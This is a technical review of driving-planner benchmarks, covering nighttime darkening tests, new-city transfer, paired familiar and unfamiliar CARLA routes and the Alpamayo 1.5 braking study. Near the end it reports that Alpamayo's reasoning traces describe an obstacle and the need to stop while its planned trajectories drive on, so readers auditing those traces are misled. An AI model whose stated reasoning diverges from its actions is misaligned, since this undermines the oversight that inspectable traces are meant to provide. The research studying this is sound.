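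Darkening the image moved every planner's trajectory at least twice as far as removing the pedestrian did. Careful drivers slow down at night, but DiffusionDrive planned to go 37% faster in the dark, SimLingo 16% faster and LTF 12% faster, and all three passed closer to the pedestrian. Only DiffusionDriveV2 slowed down clearly, by 8%, perhaps because darkening the image doesn't affect its lidar.

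### Safe because the plan is short

DiffusionDrive hits few pedestrians at 8 m/s, largely because its plans are half as long as the human driver's and often end before reaching the person. It would hit only 9.2% of pedestrians even if they were erased from the image, so its low collision rate is weak evidence of caution. If later training made it drive at a normal pace, most of this safety could disappear.

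Plan length doesn't fully explain the collision rates, since AutoVLA hits the pedestrian almost three times as often as Alpamayo 1.5 even though both plan roughly human distances. Alpamayo's rate is the same when the pedestrian is removed from the input, so its lower rate doesn't come from detecting the pedestrian. Alpamayo was also tested on fewer frames, because it needs a longer recording before and after each one.

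Short plans also complicate the main finding, that the nuScenes and NAVSIM rankings failed to predict how well planners keep clear of pedestrians in Singapore. Yang and colleagues measure this by counting the scenes in which a planner stays at least 1.5 seconds away from reaching the pedestrian. This measure partly rewards planners that barely move, and DiffusionDrive comes first on it. The comparison also covers only six planners. Two random orderings of six would have a correlation of at least 0.43, positive or negative, about 42% of the time, so the data can't rule out a moderate relationship.

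### A different city or a different kind of scene?

Data from Yang and colleagues suggest that a planner's rank depends more on the kind of scene than on the city, although their paper describes the problem as a rank failing to carry over to a new site. They scored the planners on 783 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore, then on just the 246 with a pedestrian nearby. Even though the city was the same, AutoVLA fell from first to fifth and DiffusionDriveV2 from third to last, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.09.

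The opposite comparison fits this reading. When Poh and colleagues tested four planners on streets absent from their training data, the scores fell but the planners' ranking did not change. Most of the loss came from complete failures, such as leaving the road. The share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, while its average on the remaining scenes fell by only 1.4 points.

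Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, show why a NAVSIM score can contain so little information about pedestrians. They replaced the current camera images of DrivoR, a planner without a language model, with stored features from earlier drives past the same spot. These features contain the road layout but not the current traffic. The planner still reached a PDMS of 91.1, which is higher than AutoVLA and ReCogDrive score with their cameras. DrivoR scored 93.7 with working cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored features.

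The version driving from memory avoided many collisions by going more slowly, especially where traffic was usually dense. Its speed and acceleration inputs also showed when the human driver had begun to brake. Löwens and colleagues found much larger losses in closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, where the traffic is more demanding.

### From right-hand to left-hand traffic

Yang and colleagues wrote down seven predictions from the Boston frames before calculating any results for Singapore, and four of them held. The transfer test covers five planners. It excludes Alpamayo 1.5 because NVIDIA released it too late for its predictions to be registered in advance.

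| Result | Did it carry over? | Frames needed |
|---|---|---|
| Darkening moves plans more than the pedestrian does | Yes, for every planner | 14 at most |
| Order of planners by exposure | Yes, correlation 0.90 | 10 |
| Order of planners by specificity | Just, correlation 0.60 | 40 |
| Hazard sensitivity stays below 0.15 | Not established | 57 to 1,326 to tell a planner's value from zero |

They also correctly predicted that SimLingo would collide most often, with or without the pedestrian in view. The exact values were less stable, and only 9 of 15 stayed within the range measured in Boston. The specificity result is weak evidence, since two random orderings of five planners reach a correlation of 0.60 about 17% of the time.

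The prediction about hazard sensitivity failed because 148 frames left too much uncertainty. The estimates stayed below 0.12, but the upper confidence limits for two planners were 0.18 and 0.20. The low-effort exams can therefore identify a planner that makes very short plans or reacts to irrelevant changes, but checking that a planner reacts properly to danger takes hundreds of frames in which a reaction is necessary, which ordinary recordings lack.

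### How far to trust the check-up

The substituted speeds are the largest weakness. Of the 787 cases in which the pedestrian was on the planned path, only 53 used the recorded speed. In the others, a planner might receive images from a stationary car but a speed of 8 m/s. AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 receive successive frames, so their images can contradict the speed, a conflict that ReactBench-AD avoided. One of the 53 recorded-speed cases was real avoidance, which is also 1.9%, but one case is too few to show whether the substituted speeds affected the result.

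The ego-status shortcut can also make a planner seem to ignore a pedestrian when the planner is tested at the recorded speed. If the human driver braked, the planner's inputs still show the braking after the pedestrian is removed from the image, so the planner may slow down either way.

Yang and colleagues edited only the front camera image for the VLAs, so they left out frames where another camera also showed the pedestrian. The excluded frames are likely to include people close to the side of the car. SimLingo had trained entirely on synthetic CARLA images, so its results combine the effects of a new city and a switch to real photographs. They are relevant to using SimLingo on real roads but provide little evidence about VLAs in general. Every test is open-loop, so a planner that brakes late could still do better on the road than in these results.

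### New cities in closed loop: Shift & Drift

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to test five planners in new cities. It converts drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco into 1,182 nuPlan scenarios. The planners were trained on nuPlan's US and Singapore data, and none contains a language model. As on interPlan, they receive the map and the positions of all road users.

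In a second test, Canevaro and colleagues added noise to the steering and acceleration commands on the standard Val14 scenes. The table shows the strongest version of their "drift" noise, in which an error persists for about half a second. The other vehicles replay their recorded movements.

| Planner | Val14 | Val14 with drift | New cities | Progress in new cities | New-city runs without an at-fault collision |
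|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 50% | 89% |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.3 | 42.7 | 34.0 | 36% | 86% |
| PLUTO (imitation and rules) | 92.9 | 63.4 | 36.7 | 39% | 89% |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.9 | 52.9 | 37.5 | 49% | 79% |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93.9 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 83% | 89% |

Four of the planners score within 4 points of each other on Val14 but differ by up to 36 points in the new cities. CaRL and PDM-Closed avoid collisions equally well there, and CaRL's lead comes mostly from making progress where PDM-Closed gets stuck. Including progress in the overall score can therefore reveal planners that look safe because they hardly move.

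The new scenarios also contain many more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan, so the change of city doesn't fully explain the drop. Canevaro and colleagues relaxed several scoring limits for these crowded streets, including how far a car may leave the road, because the human drivers' score fell from about 90 to 65 under the original limits. San Francisco is a milder change for planners trained mostly in US cities. CaRL scored 86.5 there and PDM-Closed 77.8, but PlanTF still scored only 40.3.

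CaRL may have an advantage because its training reward resembles the benchmark score. It was also trained in closed loop, where it had to recover from its own mistakes, and this probably explains why the noise affects it so little. ReCogDrive's reinforcement learning, which weakened its reactions to obstacles, included no closed-loop training. Canevaro and colleagues haven't separated the effects of CaRL's reward and its closed-loop training, and CaRL is the only planner of its kind in the comparison.

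## Familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same route: Fail2Drive

Tests in a new city rarely show which of the many changes made a planner fail. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) changes one thing at a time, using 100 pairs of routes in a closed-loop CARLA test. One route in each pair is familiar from the standard simulator. The other has the same road, starting point and traffic but one unfamiliar element, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. All seven learned planners tested succeeded less often on the unfamiliar versions. The success rate of SimLingo, a VLA, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%.

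### Bench2Drive, SimLingo and Orion

Researchers usually score CARLA planners on Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in 12 simulated towns. Each route contains one of 44 types of difficult situation, such as a vehicle cutting in, a construction site or a pedestrian crossing. The test routes are new to the planner, but it has trained on the same types of situation, with the same cars, cones and pedestrians. It can therefore score well by learning what CARLA's construction sites look like and which manoeuvre usually follows.

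Two of the planners in Fail2Drive contain a language model. SimLingo uses a single front camera and a VLM with about a billion parameters. It plans a path and, separately, how fast to move along it. Simple controllers turn both into steering, throttle and braking. By default, it first writes a short commentary on the traffic and its intended manoeuvre. It learned to drive by imitating PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that reads the true position of everything in the simulator.

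Orion uses six cameras. One module condenses current and past images, a language model reasons about the scene, and a generative planner produces the trajectory. On Bench2Drive, SimLingo succeeds on 67% of routes and Orion on 55%.

### What changes within a pair

The 200 Fail2Drive routes are all in one large simulated town and are 219 m long on average. The 17 scenario classes fall into four categories.

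| Category | Correct response | Examples of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Drive on as normal | A construction site in the opposite lane, a picture of a child on a bus stop |
| Visual, lateral | Steer around an obstacle | A car parked at an odd angle, a construction site without its warning sign |
| Visual, longitudinal | Slow down or stop | An animal instead of a pedestrian, a partly covered stop sign |
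| Behaviour | Do something that training rarely showed | Wait at a fully blocked road, stay behind people walking in the lane |

Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its routes, scenarios or new objects, but allow any pretraining on web data or real driving. SimLingo and Orion can therefore use whatever their VLMs learned from the web about deer or hay bales.

Gerstenecker and colleagues also checked that the routes can be solved. They extended PDM-Lite with rules for the new scenarios, and this expert succeeded on 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the unfamiliar ones. A driver given the location of everything around it can therefore complete nearly every route, but this doesn't prove that a single front camera provides enough information to do so.

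### Driving Score, Success Rate and their harmonic mean

Fail2Drive takes its two main measures from Bench2Drive. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, give the Driving Score (DS) as

DS = (1/N) Σ RCᵢ × Πⱼ pᵢⱼ

Here N is the number of routes, RCᵢ is the percentage of route i that the planner completes, and pᵢⱼ is a penalty factor of at most 1 for the j-th violation on that route. The Success Rate (SR) is the share of routes that the planner finishes in time without a violation.

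Collisions lower the Driving Score less than the Success Rate. If hitting a vehicle multiplies the Driving Score by 0.6, a planner that hits a parked truck and then finishes the route scores 60 out of 100, but the route counts as a failure in the Success Rate. SimLingo's Driving Score was 13% lower on the unfamiliar routes than on the familiar ones, and its Success Rate was 31% lower.

The harmonic mean (HM) combines the two:

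HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

SimLingo's harmonic mean of Driving Score and success rate on the unfamiliar routes is 2 × 71.7 × 55.0 / 126.7, or 62.2. A planner that never succeeds has a harmonic mean of zero, whatever its Driving Score.

### SimLingo's large drop and Orion's small one

Gerstenecker and colleagues ran each planner three times and averaged the results.

| Planner | Input | DS, familiar | DS, unfamiliar | SR, familiar | SR, unfamiliar | Relative change in SR |
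|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 24.7 | 24.5 | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 47.5 | 44.0 | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion (VLA) | Six cameras | 53.0 | 51.2 | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 74.1 | 67.1 | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo (VLA) | One camera | 82.6 | 71.7 | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 83.3 | 75.4 | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
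| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 87.8 | 73.3 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | True simulator state | 95.6 | 94.0 | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The seven learned planners' Success Rate fell by an average of 22.8%, or 15 percentage points. Among the planners that use sensors, SimLingo lost the most, and Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that VLM pretraining alone doesn't necessarily help with generalization. PlanT 2.0 lost slightly more even though it receives the position of every object, so poor perception can't be the only cause of the losses.

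Orion has the smallest relative drop, but this is weak evidence of robustness. It failed 48% of the familiar routes, so it had fewer successes to lose. On routes with an obstacle to steer around, Orion's harmonic mean rose from about 23 on the familiar versions to 34 on the unfamiliar ones. Its net loss of 6 points could also be partly due to chance. For example, if Orion succeeded only on the familiar version in 13 pairs and only on the unfamiliar version in 7, the standard error would be about 4 points. Despite its smaller drop, Orion succeeded on fewer unfamiliar routes than SimLingo.

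A generalization gap is therefore informative only alongside the scores used to calculate it. For their detailed analysis, Gerstenecker and colleagues kept only the four planners with a harmonic mean above 70 on the familiar routes, which excluded Orion.

### Blocked roads, printed walls and people in the lane

The table gives each planner's harmonic mean on the unfamiliar routes, with the relative change from the familiar ones in brackets.

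| Planner | Robustness | Visual, lateral | Visual, longitudinal | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) |
| HiP-AD | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 42.6 (−46.6%) |
| TransFuser++ | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 47.2 (−43.9%) |
| PlanT 2.0 | 82.9 (−13.7%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) |

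The behaviour scenarios caused the largest losses. In one of them, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the planner must stop and wait 60 seconds for the simulator to remove them. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell by 69.5%, although it had the exact position of the blockage. TransFuser++ had the smallest drop, 26.7%, but in one run it correctly detected the vehicle ahead and still planned to continue at full speed.

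Another scenario puts a large wall across the road, and on four of its five routes the wall carries a full-size picture of a road. All four planners fell from a harmonic mean of around 100 to zero. In one run SimLingo tried to change lanes around the wall. In another it planned along the road in the picture and correctly identified a vehicle there. A harmonic mean of zero means that the planners also failed on the fifth route, where the wall has no such picture, so the picture can't fully explain the failures. TransFuser++ failed even though it has a lidar, which measures a flat surface whatever is printed on it.

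In a third scenario, a few pedestrians walk along the lane in front of the car and sometimes pause. SimLingo's harmonic mean fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of cases, probably 13 of 15 runs. Its commentary often described following a car or a cyclist that wasn't there, which Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the language in its training data. SimLingo planned to slow down, but not enough to avoid the pedestrians. Its commentary and plan were both wrong here, but they roughly agreed, unlike the Alpamayo models' text and plans on KITScenes.

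The familiar version of these three scenarios is an empty road, so the losses combine the effect of an unfamiliar hazard with the effect of having any hazard at all. Replacing a pedestrian with an animal is a cleaner comparison because the planner has to brake in both versions.

### Unfamiliar obstacles and missing signs

The scenarios that require steering around something reduced the four planners' harmonic means by 34% on average. The hardest class blocks the lane with objects that CARLA's own scenarios don't use as obstacles. TransFuser++ scored 22.8 on it, and the other three scored between 11 and 12. The objects were plainly visible to the cameras and the lidar. Many came from the same collection as CARLA's standard objects, so an unusual visual style is unlikely to be the main problem.

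Changes to construction sites show more precisely what the planners had learned. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++ fell from 33.2 to zero. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to zero when they removed the cones and left the sign. SimLingo held up better, falling from 75.7 to 56.1. TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0 had apparently learned to change lanes in response to a particular sign or row of cones, rather than to check whether the lane was free. Both rules lead to the same action in CARLA's training data, so imitation learning doesn't favor the right one.

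Parked cars at unusual angles caused less serious problems. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often predicted the angle from their training data, but sometimes still steered around the car.

### Where the planners did well

Planners coped much better when the unfamiliar object only required them to slow down or stop, with an average loss of 7%. Many braked for animals that were not in their training data. The object detectors in TransFuser++ and HiP-AD detected deer and zebras, whose long legs resemble a person's, better than pigs and crocodiles. Snow or stickers on stop signs affected only SimLingo, whose violations rose from 6% to 33% of cases. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 also collided more often when an ordinary car, rather than an emergency vehicle, took their right of way.

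Planners had the least trouble with the robustness scenarios. They mostly drove past construction sites in other lanes, crowds on the pavement and printed pictures of children. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 slowed by about 10%, and PlanT 2.0 sometimes swerved, once for a mailbox on the centre line. These scores are only meaningful alongside the other scores, because a planner that ignores every unfamiliar object would also pass.

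### What a synthetic simulator can show

Gerstenecker and colleagues describe robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for real-world robustness. They don't claim that their results transfer directly to real roads.

Poor rendering, a common objection to simulator tests, can't by itself explain why a planner passes one route in a pair and fails the other. Both routes have the same synthetic look, and SimLingo and Orion trained on CARLA's images.

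The training data is a bigger limitation. CARLA uses a small set of obstacles in a few standard arrangements, and its pedestrians appear only in scenarios that require them, which makes shortcuts unusually easy to learn. Tens of thousands of hours of real driving include far more kinds of obstacle, so a planner trained on them may recognize more of the things that can block a road. The size of SimLingo's drop is therefore a poor estimate of how much such a planner's performance would fall. The planner is more likely to fail in the same way than by the same amount, since some planners trained on real recordings barely braked in ReactBench-AD.

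A planner trained on real images could fail in CARLA simply because the images look artificial, so even "necessary" may be too strong. SimLingo had the opposite problem with real photographs from Singapore. Researchers have nevertheless used Fail2Drive scenes to study why Alpamayo 1.5 doesn't brake for obstacles. The scores also don't measure accident rates, because the routes are deliberately difficult and some obstacles, such as walls with pictures of roads, are far rarer than others, such as stopped lorries.

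### Training on the planner's own mistakes

*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) improved SimLingo's results without using any Fail2Drive routes. It reports that SimLingo's training data contains very few near-collisions, because PDM-Lite drives too well to get into them. SimLingo gets into them often when it drives, and about 80% of its failures on Bench2Drive involve a collision.

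Their method builds on Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), in which the planner drives, an expert supplies the correct action for the situations the planner reaches, and the planner trains on those corrections. The expert must be able to handle these situations, but PDM-Lite often couldn't. PDM-Lite mostly responds to a predicted collision by braking along its planned path. Zhong and colleagues simulated PDM-Lite's plans for moments in the last 2 seconds before SimLingo's collisions, and 28% of those plans would still have led to a crash.

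They made three changes:

- The expert can also shift its path sideways by up to 3 m and, at junctions, keep moving at a quarter or half of its current speed. This reduced the share of failing plans from 28% to 19%.
- The expert takes over when braking alone would no longer prevent a collision but another plan still would. Taking over earlier would keep the planner out of the situations it needs to learn from.
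- The expert plans using only the road users within SimLingo's field of view, so SimLingo isn't asked to react to a vehicle it can't see. *LEAD* had already narrowed this difference between expert and student to train TFv6, a successor to TransFuser++.

In a separate run, the expert takes over only after a violation such as a collision. Zhong and colleagues then add the expert's plan for each moment in the 2 seconds before the violation, along with the expert's recovery afterwards. They collected about 51,000 examples in total and mixed them with the original training data.

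The Success Rate rose from 55.0% to 63.0% on Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes but hardly changed on the familiar ones (79.3% to 80.3%).

| Category | SimLingo | RoG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 86.8 | 80.7 |
| Visual, lateral | 45.9 | 51.3 |
| Visual, longitudinal | 71.1 | 81.2 |
| Behaviour | 31.2 | 62.0 |

RoG-DAgger succeeded on 80% of the fully blocked roads, although its training routes contained none. Zhong and colleagues suggest that SimLingo learned from its own near-misses to slow down or stop when anything blocks the path. An experiment on Bench2Drive supports this, because the Success Rate was 5.6 points lower without the examples from just before each violation, so learning only how to recover was not enough. The repair of ReCogDrive also carried over to unfamiliar obstacles, but without the closed-loop evidence that RoG-DAgger provides.

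RoG-DAgger succeeded on only 20% of the routes with a wall, and in one failure it seemed to detect the wall at close range but braked too little. It also became too cautious around harmless objects. With a construction site beside the road, it succeeded on 60% of routes, compared with 100% without it.

Some of the 8-point gain over the original SimLingo may come from two other changes. Zhong and colleagues also replaced its VLM with the newer Qwen3-VL-2B and turned off the written commentary. The new VLM made little difference by itself on Bench2Drive, but they don't report testing this on Fail2Drive. A fairer comparison is with a version that has the same VLM but uses PDM-Lite as its expert and more conventional takeover rules. That version reached 58.3% on the unfamiliar routes, 4.7 points below RoG-DAgger.

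### Other results since April 2026

SimLingo's commentary may hurt its driving more than it helps. Ling and colleagues ran SimLingo repeatedly on Bench2Drive with and without the commentary, which raised the Success Rate on 14.5% of routes and lowered it on 23.6%. These shares probably include some noise, because the researchers counted any difference above 10 points. If each version were run five times, one extra success would make a 20-point difference.

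They then trained a small network, BLUE, to decide from SimLingo's internal state when to write the text. BLUE called for text in about a fifth of frames and raised the Success Rate on Bench2Drive from 67.3% to 76.2%. Always writing the text gave 66.9% and never writing it gave 69.6%, so the timing evidently matters. But on Fail2Drive, BLUE improved results on both versions of the routes by similar proportions, so the gap between them barely narrowed.

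| Planner | Language model | Input | SR, familiar | SR, unfamiliar | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Yes | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| BLUE | Yes | One camera | 84.0% | 59.0% | −29.8% |
| RoG-DAgger | Yes | One camera | 80.3% | 63.0% | −21.5% |
| BevAD | No | Six cameras | 83.3% | 68.7% | −17.6% |
| TFv6 | No | Cameras and lidar | 93.3% | 70.7% | −24.3% |
| BridgeDrive | No | Cameras and lidar | 95.0% | 75.0% | −21.1% |

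The three planners without a language model score highest on the unfamiliar routes. They also have more sensors than SimLingo, so the table can't show what a language model would add to a planner with the same sensors.

The highest scores so far come from a hybrid resembling the one on interPlan. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) adds a camera-and-lidar perception module to SimLingo, and conventional software for tasks such as passing an obstacle or joining traffic. A second VLM proposes which task is needed. These additions raised SimLingo's average Success Rate across familiar and unfamiliar routes from 67.2% to 80.0%, before the team adapted anything to Fail2Drive.

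It reached 92.0% after they revised the software using 68 of the 200 routes. They changed no network weights, but the scenarios were no longer unfamiliar to the system as a whole, so the 80.0% is better evidence of generalization. The VLM seems useful for choosing tasks. On 62 Bench2Drive routes, with the AutoMoT planner in place of SimLingo, the full system succeeded on 60. It succeeded on 50 when simple decision trees chose the tasks instead of the VLM.

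## Why Alpamayo 1.5 describes an obstacle and does not brake for it

On ReactBench-AD, the reasoning trace of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 usually included the pedestrian and the need to brake, but its trajectory continued into the pedestrian. By contrast, when SimLingo failed to brake for people in its lane on Fail2Drive, its commentary was often wrong too.

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the model. They conclude that its image representation contains the obstacle and that its trajectory generator can brake, but that the obstacle has too little influence on how far the car plans to drive. They call this a "perception–action binding gap". Co-author Marco Pavone also led NVIDIA's work on Alpamayo.

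### How Alpamayo 1.5 produces a trajectory

According to NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the planner normally uses four cameras, two facing forward and two covering the sides. Each supplies four frames spanning 0.4 seconds. The planner also receives the car's position and heading at 16 points in the last 1.6 seconds, from which it can work out the car's speed.

Like the first version, Alpamayo 1.5 uses a VLM (8.2 billion parameters) to write the reasoning trace and a second network (2.3 billion) to generate the trajectory, which covers the next 6.4 seconds. The second network uses the trace and the VLM's representation of the images and the car's motion, but the design does not force it to give any of the three a particular weight.

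The second network uses flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a trajectory in small steps. *Alpamayo-R1*, the paper on the first version, describes the training. The network receives a mixture of noise ε and a human driver's recorded accelerations and curvatures a:

aₜ = t × a + (1 − t) × ε

The network learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise ε to the recording a. To plan, it starts from pure noise at t = 0 and takes ten steps, each a tenth of the predicted direction. For example, if the noise is an acceleration of +1 m/s² and the correct value is −2 m/s² (braking), the direction is −3, and ten steps of −0.3 lead to −2. The full network does this for 64 accelerations and 64 curvatures at once, and predicts a new direction at every step. Different noise leads to a different trajectory, so Cercola and colleagues sampled six trajectories for each scene.

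A simple motion model then adds the accelerations to the car's current speed. With no acceleration, the plan covers 64 m in 6.4 seconds at 10 m/s, and 32 m at 5 m/s. The planned distance therefore depends on the current speed unless the generator outputs braking.

### Three possible causes

An unsafe plan can have three causes, and each would need a different repair:

- The model's representation of the images doesn't contain the obstacle.
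- The generator can't produce a trajectory that brakes hard enough.
- The representation contains the obstacle and the generator can brake, but the obstacle has too little influence on the plan.

To tell them apart, Cercola and colleagues used Fail2Drive to build pairs of CARLA scenes that differ only in whether a stationary obstacle is in the lane 8 to 30 m ahead. They had 144 obstacle scenes at six sites and 91 at six new sites with different layouts and scenery. Their main measure is footprint intrusion, the share of sampled trajectories in which the car's outline passes over the obstacle's. It was 58.1% at the first six sites and 65.0% at the new ones.

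Alpamayo 1.5 probably has the information that an obstacle is present when it fails to brake. A linear classifier could detect the obstacle from the model's internal representation of the images with an AUC of 0.998, meaning that it correctly ranks a scene with an obstacle against one without 99.8% of the time. Yet the model produced trajectories that ran into the obstacle in every scene where it was 8 to 12 m away.

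The classifier shows that the information is available, but not that the generator uses it. The classifier's task was also fairly easy, because the paired scenes differed only in the obstacle. Telling whether an object blocks the way is harder than detecting that something is there.

### What the plan depends on

Cercola and colleagues then took 120 ordinary driving clips from the US and removed or replaced one input at a time. Removing the speed history shifted the plan along the road about 10 times as much as blanking the cameras did, and about 12 times as much in 120 clips that NVIDIA classes as rare events. Swapping the reasoning trace for another had the smallest effect. The images had much more relative influence on steering than on motion along the road.

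This resembles the blank-image tests on VAD. When the road ahead is clear, driving on is correct with or without images, so a ratio of ten isn't necessarily a fault.

The test on real recordings has a similar weakness. In 273 moments with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance had a correlation of 0.65 with the car's speed and 0.01 with the distance to the object. But most of these objects were cars parked at the kerb, which a good planner would also have driven past. The paired CARLA scenes are much better evidence, because the obstacle in them did block the lane.

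In a test of whether the reasoning trace influences the plan, a stopped car was turned sideways at a fixed distance of 8 m. The share of traces that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance increased by only 0.41 m. Turning the car also changes the images, so the paper treats this result only as supporting evidence.

The result is less striking than it looks because, at 8 m, most trajectories already braked almost to a stop, though too late to avoid contact, so there was little distance left to cut. A car standing sideways also takes up less of the lane's length, which probably left the planner more room. The swapped traces in ReactBench-AD are better evidence that the trace has some effect on braking, but not enough.

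### Collisions in closed loop

ReactBench-AD couldn't show whether a planner brakes harder as it gets closer to an obstacle. Cercola and colleagues tested this in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator. They ran 24 scenes with and without a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead in the lane. Adding the vehicle raised front collisions from about a quarter of the scenes to about four fifths, an increase of 54 percentage points. Alpamayo 1.5 drove 18 scenes without a collision when the vehicle was absent, but collided in 13 of them when it was present. At distances of 8 to 24 m, gentle braking of 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² would have been enough.

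An inserted vehicle might look unnatural, so a second test used a vehicle that was already driving ahead in the recording. In one version the vehicle drove on, and in the other it stopped at a point it had passed in the recording. Alpamayo 1.5 had to brake to avoid the stopped vehicle in 24 of the 38 scenes. In those 24, it slowed by about 2 m/s compared with the version where the vehicle drove on, but still hit the stopped vehicle in 13. It never hit the vehicle that drove on. With so few scenes, the true collision rate could be from a third to three quarters, but even a third would be very poor for stopping behind another vehicle.

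Two other planners showed related problems. Senna, a VLM that chooses a manoeuvre in words, decided to slow down or stop in 12% of cases whether or not there was an obstacle, although it frequently mentioned the stopped vehicle. Changing its speed input changed how often it braked. VaVAM has no language model and receives no speed reading. It ran into obstacles less often than Alpamayo 1.5 in single plans, but in closed loop it collided at the same rate and left the road in most runs. Removing the speed input therefore doesn't look like enough to fix the problem, although VaVAM differs from Alpamayo in many other ways.

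### Pushing the trajectory towards a stop

Cercola and colleagues next tried to restore the missing influence without retraining. They added a term to each of the generator's steps:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt × v(xₖ, tₖ; c) − ηₖ × ∇E(xₖ; s)

xₖ is the partly formed trajectory after k steps, v is the direction the network predicts, c is the information the network normally receives, and Δt is the step size. Without the last term, this is ordinary flow matching. E is a penalty for driving too far, and ∇E is the direction in which the penalty grows fastest, so subtracting it pushes the trajectory towards a stop. The strength ηₖ starts at zero and is greatest halfway through. The signal s specifies whether to intervene, as well as the obstacle's distance and length.

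The main part of the penalty is approximately

E = average of wᵢ × max(0, rᵢ − d_safe)²

where rᵢ is the distance travelled by the i-th planned point, and the weights wᵢ emphasise the later points. The stopping distance d_safe is the distance to the obstacle's centre, minus half its length, the car's own front length and a safety buffer. If these are 25, 2.3, 4 and 1 m, d_safe is 17.7 m. A planned point 20 m ahead adds 2.3² = 5.3 times its weight to the average, a point 30 m ahead adds 151 times its weight, and a point 15 m ahead adds nothing. Smaller terms discourage speeding up, reversing and jerky motion. The calculation adds 3.8 milliseconds to a planning time of 2.3 seconds.

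With exact obstacle positions, intrusion fell from 58.1% to 14.5% at the first six sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new ones. In all the remaining cases at the first six sites, the obstacle was 8 m away, where a car or truck leaves no room to stop. Braking therefore probably could not have prevented about a quarter of the original intrusions at those sites.

In the 24 closed-loop scenes that required braking, guidance reduced collisions from 13 to zero. It was very cautious, leaving a median gap of 18 m to the stopped vehicle. Guidance was switched on throughout and used the vehicle's exact position, so the test doesn't show that a car could drive this way.

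The unguided trajectories that braked almost to a stop at 8 m are better evidence that the generator can brake than the guided results Cercola and colleagues cite. In the guided runs, the extra term acts directly on the trajectory, and a strong enough term would stop almost any generator's plan.

A simpler method would be to sample six trajectories and choose the safest. Cercola and colleagues argue that this often can't work, because all six hit the object in 21.5% of the real scenes. But they also report that only 2.5% of the sampled trajectories in their 273 recorded scenes hit the object. At that rate, all six could hit it in at most 2.5% of scenes, so the two figures must come from different set-ups.

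### Estimating the obstacle's position from the model

A usable version would have to detect and locate the obstacle itself. Cercola and colleagues trained small readouts on Alpamayo's internal representation of the images to estimate whether an obstacle was present and how far away it was, without changing the model. The simplest readout summarised each feature by its mean, maximum and spread over the whole image, which discards most of the information about where things are. Another used attention, which let it give more weight to the relevant parts of the image.

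| Source of the obstacle's position | Intrusion, first six sites | Intrusion, new sites | Average distance error, new sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 58.1% | 65.0% | – |
| Whole-image summary, wide camera | 13.4% | 28.6% | 3.28 m |
| Whole-image summary, wide and telephoto cameras | 16.1% | 18.5% | 2.43 m |
| Attention, wide camera | 16.3% | 11.7% | 2.21 m |
| Exact position | 14.5% | 6.0% | 0 m |

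At the first six sites, the simplest readout had slightly less intrusion than exact positions, but it also caused unnecessary braking, shortening plans on empty roads by an average of 4.63 m. The attention readout performed almost as well as exact positions at the new sites and had no measurable adverse effect on empty roads. However, the empty-road result comes from only 12 scenes, and even zero false alarms in that many scenes would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as about 22%.

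The readouts failed when the images changed from CARLA to AlpaSim's reconstructions of real streets. The presence readout could no longer separate scenes with a stopped vehicle from those without, and the distance estimates were not specific enough to use. Retraining the readouts on AlpaSim images restored detection and distance, but they still couldn't reliably distinguish a stopped vehicle blocking the lane from one driving ahead. A car that braked for both would be unusable in traffic, so the AUC of 0.998 doesn't mean the model's representation contains a ready-made signal to brake.

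In a separate test of deciding when to intervene, adding the reasoning trace to a visual detector raised the share of necessary interventions it caught from 71% to 87%, but also raised false alarms from 11% to 18%. With the better readout used for guidance, the trace caught only 0.9 percentage points more and added 16.7 points of false alarms. The trace also gives no distance in metres.

### NVIDIA's claims and tests

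NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), an overview of the Alpamayo models, says their traces make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". But someone reading the traces from ReactBench-AD would often have wrongly expected the car to stop.

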